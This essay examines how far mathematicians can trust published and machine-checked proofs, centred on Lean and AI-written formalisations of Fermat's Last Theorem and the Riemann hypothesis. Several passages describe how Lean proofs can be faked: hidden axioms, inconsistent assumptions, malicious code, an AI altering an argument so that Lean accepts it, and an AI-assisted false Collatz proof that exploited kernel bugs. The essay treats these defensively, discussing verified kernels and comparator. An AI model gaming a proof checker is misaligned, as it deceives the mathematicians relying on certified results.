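Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, argue that mathematicians trust published work too much. Authors leave gaps in their proofs, referees check only some of them, and later readers assume the rest are sound because the work was published. Mathematics journals print fewer corrections than journals in other fields, and Frans and Kosolosky doubt that fewer errors are the reason. They cite Hill, who found counterexamples to a published article. The journal responded with a correction that omitted many of the flaws and introduced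 a new mistake, and more than two years later Hill was still trying to publish the counterexamples.

The available figures do not show how common errors are in published proofs. Frans and Kosolosky cite Philip Davis for the claim that half contain errors, but Greiffenhagen quotes the passage, and in it Davis is repeating what an editor had told him "somewhat in jest". In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, but calculating a rate would also require a count of the sound papers. Frans and Kosolosky see no reason to think that most published results are false.

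Most of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed answered such worries by saying that the community will find the mistakes in important papers, because people use those papers. Granville gives a good example. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a breakthrough on small gaps between primes. They had only sketched the proofs of some technical lemmas, but similar lemmas were familiar and experts believed the result. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan developed the method further and found, to their surprise, that it gave infinitely many pairs of primes at most 16 apart, which was suspiciously close to the twin prime conjecture. They traced their steps back to one of the lemmas and found a counterexample. Goldston and Yıldırım later found a correct version with János Pintz, and Zhang's breakthrough built on it.

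Granville also describes a less successful case, that of Daniel Biss, who published several papers on topology in leading journals in the early 2000s. A mistake in one proposition invalidated the main result of a paper in *Annals of Mathematics*. Nikolai Mnëv found the mistakes and quietly told Biss and other experts. No retraction followed, and after four years Mnëv made the problem public because he worried that other people would build on the work. Until then, specialists could know that the paper was wrong, but other readers had only its publication in the journal to rely on.

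The editors' reply therefore defends famous theorems better than it defends published proofs. Years of use did not expose the mistake in Voevodsky's lemma, and many papers are never used. Editors were already complaining of too many papers and too few referees before OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, three of which failed because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the Lean proof assistant.

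Frans and Kosolosky suggest that journals publish sooner and let readers filter out the mistakes afterwards. That would leave more of the checking to readers, and Dreher and Heinze's evidence suggests that many of them accept theorems without a full check. Frans and Kosolosky's proposal that referees state publicly which steps they have checked is more promising. It would take a referee a few extra minutes, and anyone wanting to cite the theorem could see which parts of the proof still needed checking.

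## What a proof assistant certifies

Even if referees published a list of the steps they had checked, someone else would still have to check the rest. A proof assistant checks every step, including those no referee would spend time on. But it checks only what someone has written in its formal language, so people still have to make sure the code expresses what they meant.

### How Lean checks a theorem

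Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft, and it is now the proof assistant that mathematicians like best. Users write definitions and a statement as code, then add a proof. Modus ponens makes a very short example, which students build for themselves in Naskrecki's *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*. In Lean it looks like this:

```
theorem modus_ponens (P Q : Prop) : (P → Q) → P → Q :=
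  fun f p => f p
```

The first line introduces two propositions, P and Q, and states that if P implies Q and P holds, then Q holds. Lean treats a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The second line is the proof, which takes such a function, f, and a proof of P, p, and applies f to p. An expression like this is called a proof term.

Every expression in Lean has a type, and a statement is itself a type. A term proves a statement if its type is that statement. The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement. Here p is a proof of P, and f turns proofs of P into proofs of Q, so f p is a proof of Q, as the statement requires. If the second line ended with p instead of f p, it would give a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q, and the kernel would reject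 the theorem.

The line of code from Euclid's proof works in the same way. The library theorem is a function that takes a proof that p is prime and returns a proof that p does not divide 1.

Proof terms for real theorems can be enormous, and people rarely write them out. Instead they use tactics, which are commands that build the term. A mistake in a tactic doesn't put the result at risk, because the kernel checks the term the tactic produces. Likewise, the kernel checks the term in the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

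Most Lean proofs also rely on up to three standard axioms. One is a form of the axiom of choice. Another makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and the third lets users treat related objects as equal, much as people count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number. Users can add their own axioms, or write `sorry` where a proof is missing. Lean records a `sorry` as an axiom, so anyone who prints the axioms behind a theorem will see that its proof is unfinished. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) thought that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, but did not rule out extra axioms altogether.

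Mathlib, the library that Lean users draw on, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). No researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls the "trust bottleneck". Mathlib helps because the kernel has checked its theorems too, so a Lean proof cannot rest on a published lemma whose proof is wrong, as the doctoral thesis in Greiffenhagen's interviews did.

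### Twenty work-years and eleven days

The Kepler conjecture, which Hales proved, is that no arrangement of equal spheres in three dimensions is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The 1998 proof combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculations. The referees for *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published the written part in 2005. Under its policy on computer-assisted proofs, referees would check the human part in the usual way but would not necessarily go through the computer part line by line. They would instead examine the precautions taken against errors.

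Hales was not satisfied with 99% and led a team that rewrote the whole proof for proof assistants. They finished in 2014. The project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines of code, nearly all of it written by hand.

AI systems can now do this kind of translation, called autoformalisation. In August 2026 a group of AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument. In their early attempts they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform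 that kept a map of which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove next. Humans gave only occasional instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

Line counts exaggerate the difference between the two projects, because AI systems write long-winded code. Hales notes that an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. Even so, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year, £1 million grant for which he promised only to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known by the 1980s.

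Buzzard compiled Anthropic's code and it checked out, but he pointed out that mathematicians had learned almost nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from it. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he said he had already been 99.9% sure of the proof, and that most number theorists were 100% sure. He was excited because the same methods could check work that people have good reason to doubt, including papers that assume results "known to the experts".

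In November 2026 Buzzard returned to Xena to explain how to interpret the phrase "checked in Lean", especially when AI has written the code. He listed four questions to ask before relying on that claim.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In Lean, one can state that for all a, b, c and n in ℕ, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false because ℕ, Lean's set of whole numbers, includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, since false statements can be well formed. Adding the condition that a, b and c are not 0 repairs it.

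People would soon discover this mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes one from a project on the prime number theorem. The project needed an inequality that involved n^(3/2), and an AI coding tool wrote the Lean version. AlphaProof, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, proved it very quickly. Then a contributor noticed that the code used whole-number division, which discards the remainder, so 3/2 evaluated to 1 and n^(3/2) became n^1. When n is 100, the code gives 100 instead of 1,000.

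Tao took most of the blame, because he had looked over the statement and thought it seemed right. He added that a person might have wondered why the lemma was so easy to prove, whereas an AI tool may not. The project would probably have caught the mistake later, when somebody tried to use the lemma and found that it did not give what they needed. But nothing else in the project depends on the final theorem, so this safeguard doesn't protect it, and somebody has to read its statement with care.

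Sometimes the code is correct but proves a different result. OpenAI's release of October 2026 included 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary itself impressive. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture.

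Comparing statements takes much longer when the theorem is about complicated objects. Anyone who knows about powers of whole numbers can read Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder, because its statement has to define every group on the list. Axiom's agents produced 43.1 million lines of code for the classification in 24 days, and found 34 noteworthy places where the published proof needed changing. The theorem's statement draws on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, so the definitions come from Tau Ceti, a library that AI wrote. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

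He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents managed to prove it. If a bad definition had left a real sporadic group off the list, that group would be a counterexample, so the formal theorem would be false and have no proof. But a proof doesn't rule out definitions that are too broad. If one of the families on the list included every finite group, the theorem would be true and very easy to prove.

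Even when the statement is faithful, the Lean proof may not follow the prose proof that came with it, a problem DeDeo and Duede raised. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had proved that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite, when a suitable force acts on the fluid, but the paper found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system told to produce code that Lean accepts may change an argument to get it through. Lean does not check for such changes, and the theorem is proved with or without them.

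They also show that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so a perfect automatic translator is impossible. A mathematician can still check one translation of one theorem, just as people can find proofs without a general method for finding them.

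### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles code, it builds the proof terms and sends them to the kernel. Anyone can compile a short proof on a laptop. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his machine ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could not say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling the proof took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

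In principle, anyone can thus inspect the proof of a theorem about three whole numbers, but very few people have the equipment to do so. In October 2026 de Moura, by then chief architect of Lean, warned that current methods for rechecking proofs with outside software cannot handle projects of this size. One existing project had passed 50 million lines, and people were proposing libraries of more than a billion.

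### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile without proving the theorem it seems to prove. It may contain a `sorry` or an added axiom in place of most of the proof. Rute mentions the simpler trick of introducing inconsistent assumptions just before the theorem, where a reader may overlook them. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem is then easy to prove but worthless.

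Lean code can also run programs that change how Lean handles other code. The Lean reference manual therefore distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit a fault in the system. It tells readers to treat AI-written proofs as malicious if nobody has reviewed them. This is a precaution, since nobody yet knows what such code contains.

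The manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking suspect proofs. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement, and comparator checks that the proof in a separate, untrusted file proves exactly that statement. It runs the untrusted code in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, so that it cannot interfere with the check. Comparator's documentation lists the tool's own requirements, including a working sandbox and a correct kernel.

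Anthropic used comparator to confirm that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem proves the version already in Mathlib, and Buzzard repeated the check. The proof uses only the three standard axioms and, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, contains no `sorry`. The answer to the third question is therefore yes, provided the kernel works properly.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

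In July 2026 the kernel accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written by another programmer in a different language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

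Lean's (2026) release notes for the fix describe two unrelated bugs. The kernel left out a check on one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check but had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a few days before Kumar's disproof appeared. The disproof exploited both. Comparator did not help because it relies on the same checkers. De Moura stresses that the kernel's bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean.

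Two checkers with unrelated bugs, like two independent readers of a proof, are unlikely to miss the same accidental mistake. But somebody who wants to get an invalid proof accepted can search for one that triggers both bugs, and AI has made that search much easier. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Paulson, Isabelle's developer, drew harsher conclusions in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He compared keeping proof terms for outside checkers to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, after a breakdown, that it doesn't work either. His main complaint was that Lean's kernel does too much. Complicated definitions are built into it, so a mistake there can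 introduce a contradiction, a risk Isabelle avoids by having users derive such definitions from a few basic principles.

Paulson is right that a smaller kernel leaves less room for bugs, though he admits that Isabelle has had some too. His doubts about independent checkers now look too strong. Soon after the Collatz incident, an AI system specialising in computer security found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Those bugs came from a deliberate search, so there is still no known case of nanoda stopping a false proof that people were about to believe.

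Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wrote in *Riemann con leche* in December 2026 that he had seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to (Breitner, 2026). He still thought that Lean needed a better defence than adding more checkers and hoping that their bugs would not overlap.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

That defence is a verified kernel, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each step in set theory as it ran, but this made it too slow. The alternative was to prove once that the checker's method is sound.

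In October 2026 Lean began to ship with four additional kernels, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. According to the proof, everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so con-leche will never accept a contradiction unless the set theory contains one. It is also fast enough to check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

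A program can still fail if the software that runs it has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to have exactly the same bug. The other two additions are nanoda and lean4lean. Mario Carneiro and others have been working for years on a proof that lean4lean is correct, and de Moura expected them to finish within a few months.

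These kernels are only partly independent of each other. Con-leche and con-ron run on different software but share a design, so a mistake in the design would affect both. Lean4lean copies the official kernel closely, which is why it had the same bug in July. The official kernel also checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. If a bug in that kernel had let a faulty proof through, con-leche's guarantee would be unfounded.

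Claude's part in this raises a further worry, because Claude also writes many of the proofs that people want to check. If Claude tended to overlook a certain kind of mistake, it might make that mistake in a proof and also write a checker that fails to catch it. With an ordinary program this would be a serious problem, much like letting authors choose a referee who shares their blind spots. A machine-checked consistency proof reduces the problem, since the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and Breitner could concentrate on whether the theorem about con-leche was stated correctly. But someone who doubted the official kernel would want other kernels to check that proof too. People soon relied on con-leche for important results. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the Lean community turned to con-leche to check it.

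### Trust in foundations, definitions and people

Someone who accepts a theorem because several kernels have checked it no longer has to trust its author or hope that the referees checked the right steps carefully. They don't have to trust the proofs in the papers it builds on either, because Lean has rechecked whatever the new proof uses. They also need to trust the kernels much less than they did in July.

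People who rely on Lean have to trust its foundations, which are based on type theory and not on the ZFC axioms. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that anything provable in ZFC can be translated into a type theory like Lean's, and that a version of that type theory can be translated back into ZFC with some extra axioms, which assert that certain extremely large sets exist. So a hidden contradiction in Lean's theory would probably mean a contradiction in a form of set theory that specialists have studied for decades without finding one. Even with a verified kernel, users have to assume that Lean's theory is consistent, because Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

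Definitions need more attention, since people keep adding new ones. A definition is to a theorem what a specification is to a program, and no proof can show that a definition captures what mathematicians had in mind. Experts review additions to Mathlib, and Buzzard is happy to trust it. In October 2026, Tau Ceti already had more than 3 million lines to Mathlib's 2.5 million and was growing quickly, so AI systems may be producing definitions faster than people can read them.

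The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knew OpenAI's results were true until he had studied them and convinced himself. His description of trust in Lean as an appeal to authority fits someone who reads only the announcement. Someone who has read the formal statement and checked the proof with several kernels relies on authority much less, but still depends on whoever vetted the definitions.

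Mathematicians can test a definition by proving facts that should follow from it. For instance, the largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so a definition that gave a group of any other size would be wrong. Passing this test doesn't show that the definition is right, because a different group could have the same number of elements. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which facts would distinguish the Monster from every other group and then check that the code proves them.

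## Certified proofs that nobody yet understands

Checking a definition of the Monster takes an expert, but the Riemann hypothesis needs only a few definitions, which specialists had vetted before anyone had a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short note, with no paper. The note put the written version at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the text ran to about 60,000 pages. Reading it at ten pages a day would take 16 years.

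The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, this function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1 and a is the real part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

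These zeros determine how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, π(x) and li(x) differ by less than √x · log(x)/(8π) once x reaches 2,657. At x = 10²² this limit is about 200 billion, and the actual difference is about 1.9 billion.

Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions, which are similar to the zeta function, to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those that leave 3 when divided by 4.

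### A day of checking

Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, only a few lines long. It states that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The number 1 is excluded because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there. The 1/2 in the code is an ordinary fraction. With whole-number division, which caused the mistake in Tao's prime number project, it would be 0.

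The number theorist Andrew Sutherland kept a public log of the checks at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Simon DeDeo, who had written about matching formal proofs to informal ones, compiled the code next.

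Sutherland also exported the bare proof to a single 62-gigabyte file, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere with the checkers. Nanoda accepted the file after 28 minutes. Con-leche, the kernel with its own consistency proof, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland had to build a newer version. Lean4lean hit its limit on computing steps in five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

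To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, members of the community also wrote a short file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two separate tools found that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo describes starting again from the original archive, searching every file for unproved assumptions and finding no errors. Dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same export file.

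On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, declaring "full confidence" in the result (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules still require a refereed publication and a two-year wait, but number theorists could rely on the theorem.

Nobody read the proof that day, but members of the community compared files, ran each other's checkers and posted their logs. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory could repeat the main checks. Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks were not fully independent, because both used Claude to run them, and Claude had helped write the proof and one of the kernels. Nanoda and the many separate builds reduce that worry. The proof is transferable in an unusual sense, because an expert can become convinced by running programs, without trusting Alpöge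 or following the argument. It is not surveyable, because no one could go through it all.

### What people understand so far

Mathematicians do know roughly how the argument goes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, maps fourteen components of the proof and also sums up the whole argument in three stages:

1. Take a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to y, and subtract its expected value. Show that the difference stays below a limit only slightly larger than √y throughout certain long stretches, each running from some Y to Y^(3/2), and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out.
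2. Show that a zero with real part above 1/2 would contradict this limit. So there is no such zero.
3. Use a symmetry of the zeta function that pairs each of the remaining zeros, s, with another at 1 − s. A zero with real part below 1/2 would have a partner above 1/2, so there is none of those either.

Most of the difficulty is in the first stage. The proof reaches the limit through chains of about √x "theta lifts", which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, and uses large parts of modern number theory.

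Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main inequality but only reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it. A week later *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that still leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's late-November summary: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

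On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had already spent months on the draft. Later that day, Vakil noted that readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Experts could at least read Masullo's draft, but it did not give them a certified result.

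### A committee and a mass release

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Clay prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

Deciding what this theorem should state takes more judgement. Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem asks for a theory with properties at least as strong as those in certain published lists of axioms, and specialists have to decide whether a given construction qualifies. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on,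 a problem that no kernel could have detected.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 6 October as 722 manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The release had no committee to check it and no single famous statement for everyone to examine. DeMillo and Lipton count 162 papers with machine-checked proofs, while in November Buzzard put the number of results with Lean code at 290. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) found "astonishing and important mathematics" in the release. They also note that OpenAI had retracted some results, that many of the written proofs differ from their Lean versions, and that most of the written proofs are impenetrable.

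Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent eight to ten hours on an average paper. At that rate, one report on each manuscript would take one person 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years of work. This estimate is probably too low, since these papers are harder to read than most.

### Thurston on understanding

In his 1994 reply to Jaffe and Quinn, Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, not just how they prove theorems. He thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem reflected a desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

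Thurston had learned this partly from his own early success. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained. But he had written his papers for readers who shared his background, and he had given people answers when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking so that others could contribute.

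A correct proof can damage a field if it settles a question without giving people ideas to work with. DeMillo and Lipton cite a similar warning from Tao, who worries that undigested machine solutions will discourage people from looking for more instructive ones. Work on the Riemann proof since November suggests that people have not been discouraged in that case, but two weeks is a short time, and few problems are as famous.

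### Specification, regress and utility

DeMillo and Lipton go further than Thurston. Returning to their 1979 argument, they say that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all", and they call OpenAI's release industrial pollution. They think automated proof is a dead end for three reasons, which they call specification, regress and utility.

Before a machine can prove a conjecture, somebody has to state it formally, and an AI system may state the wrong thing. This is a serious problem for the October release, where dozens of the Lean files do not state the paper's main theorem. But the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and Mathlib's contributors wrote them before there was a proof to fit them to. Nobody has to check the thousands of other definitions in Alpöge's code to know that the theorem is true. A bad definition inside a proof may stop the proof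 from working, but if the kernel is sound, only a mistake in the definitions that the final statement uses can make the code prove the wrong thing.

DeMillo and Lipton also predict that provers "will always report FAILED" on truly interesting theorems, because the definitions constantly change. Their closing example treats the Riemann hypothesis as open. They consider Riemann's proposal that all the zeros lie on the critical line a far greater achievement than raising the proportion known to lie there from 40 to 60 per cent. They are right about that, but their prediction failed almost at once, and their 1979 forecast about program verifiers had also failed.

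Using a program to check a proof raises the question of who checks the program. A mathematician who accepts a Lean proof has to trust the compiler, the kernel and the translation of the statement into Lean. DeMillo and Lipton also list the AI model's reasoning, but the kernel checks the finished proof whoever or whatever wrote it. The translation of the proof itself matters only if somebody also wants to use the Lean code to confirm a written proof.

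Lean's release notes describe two unrelated bugs behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, although it has been blamed on "shared architectural blind spots" in Lean's kernel and the checker nanoda. The episode is therefore no reason to think that a second checker adds nothing.

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can insert a flaw into the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself, without leaving a trace in any source code. Reading a kernel's code is therefore not enough to rule out such a flaw. Using checkers built with different compilers helps, because somebody would have to corrupt all the compilers in compatible ways.

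Ordinary bugs are a more likely danger. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus proof look checked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Sutherland used that version to compile the Riemann code, so compiling it would not have settled the matter. Separate programs then checked the exported proof, which makes the case for the theorem much stronger. People still have to trust some software, but no single program could have let a false proof through unnoticed.

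DeMillo and Lipton ask what use it is to know that a proof exists when nobody can read it, even if the statement is right and the checkers are flawless. Like Thurston, they value proofs for the techniques that people take from them and use elsewhere.

Knowing that the theorem is true is useful even to people who don't understand theta lifts. Schoenfeld's limit on the error in counting primes no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and neither does a version of the Miller–Rabin test. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite number has a fairly small witness, a number that proves it composite. Eric Bach later proved, under the same hypothesis, that some witness to n is below 2(log n)². For a number with 300 digits, that is about 954,000. A computer can now try every candidate below that limit, and if none is a witness, the number is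 certainly prime. Readers no longer have to trust that someone picked the candidates at random. The practical gain is modest, because there were already other ways to prove that such numbers are prime.

The objection is also too pessimistic about whether people can learn from proofs that machines find. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results. OpenAI had announced the results in August, with manuscripts that people had prepared with AI help. The audit found no confirmed error in a main result, although one reviewer could not fully check a chapter because its analysis was too compressed. An earlier audit had reported an error in another chapter, but the reviewer had checked a formula that differed from the one in the paper because software had dropped a bar from above a symbol while extracting the text.

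Other mathematicians, some of them also using AI, soon built on the August results. Two teams used OpenAI's construction of a "non-sofic" group, one that finite permutations cannot approximate, to find further examples. So DeMillo and Lipton have a good case against leaving proofs in a form that nobody can read, but a weaker one against finding proofs by machine, since people can rewrite what a machine finds.

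### Responsibility, reliability and use

The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected on the day of the release that nobody could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof or even to understand it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. This last standard is too high. No mathematician could have confirmed the classification of finite simple groups with full certainty in 1981 either, and within a day the Riemann proof had passed stricter checks than almost any published theorem.

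The complaint about responsibility is harder to answer. Authors normally have to answer questions about their proofs and give up steps they cannot defend, which De Toffoli considers part of being justified. Alpöge, quoted by McBurnett, wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He took responsibility for releasing the code, and the people who certified it took responsibility for saying that it proves the theorem, but nobody could yet explain and defend the whole argument. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, saw some comfort in there being at least a human author to talk to. The Association for Human Mathematics also wants democratic oversight of AI companies because they now hold so much scientific power, a concern that would remain even if every number theorist understood the proof.

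De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be shareable, intelligible and a source of insight, so the code does not count as one. If we use the word that way, we need another word for what entitles people to rely on the theorem. It is simpler to say that mathematicians have a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not yet a complete informal one.

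Reliability is what matters to Hales. His formal proof about sphere packing removed remaining doubts but gave little new insight into spheres. Avigad and colleagues also want formal proofs to provide a library of definitions and theorems that people can explore, improve and use in new work, and they warn that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". In their example, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise Viazovska's work on sphere packing. The team already working on the eight-dimensional case found it easier to discard the AI's code and write their own, with AI help, than to clean it up.

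The two positions fit different cases. Hardly anybody doubted Viazovska's theorem or Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of either has to be useful for something other than removing doubt. With the Riemann hypothesis, the main question was whether it was true, and even unreadable code was valuable because it answered that question.

A laboratory can also try to provide both. Avigad and colleagues praise Anthropic's work in August on the zeros of the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote up its result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, worked out how it related to earlier research, and Claude and another colleague produced a Lean version. Other mathematicians then built on the result.

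### Checking without reading

Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, writes that for three centuries, apart from a few contested exceptions, human mathematicians understood the results they certified. This is slightly overstated, since nobody had read the whole classification of finite simple groups. But certification and understanding usually came together, because people had to understand a proof fairly well to write it, and referees had to follow at least the main argument to approve it. Readers who checked a proof learned something about why the theorem was true.

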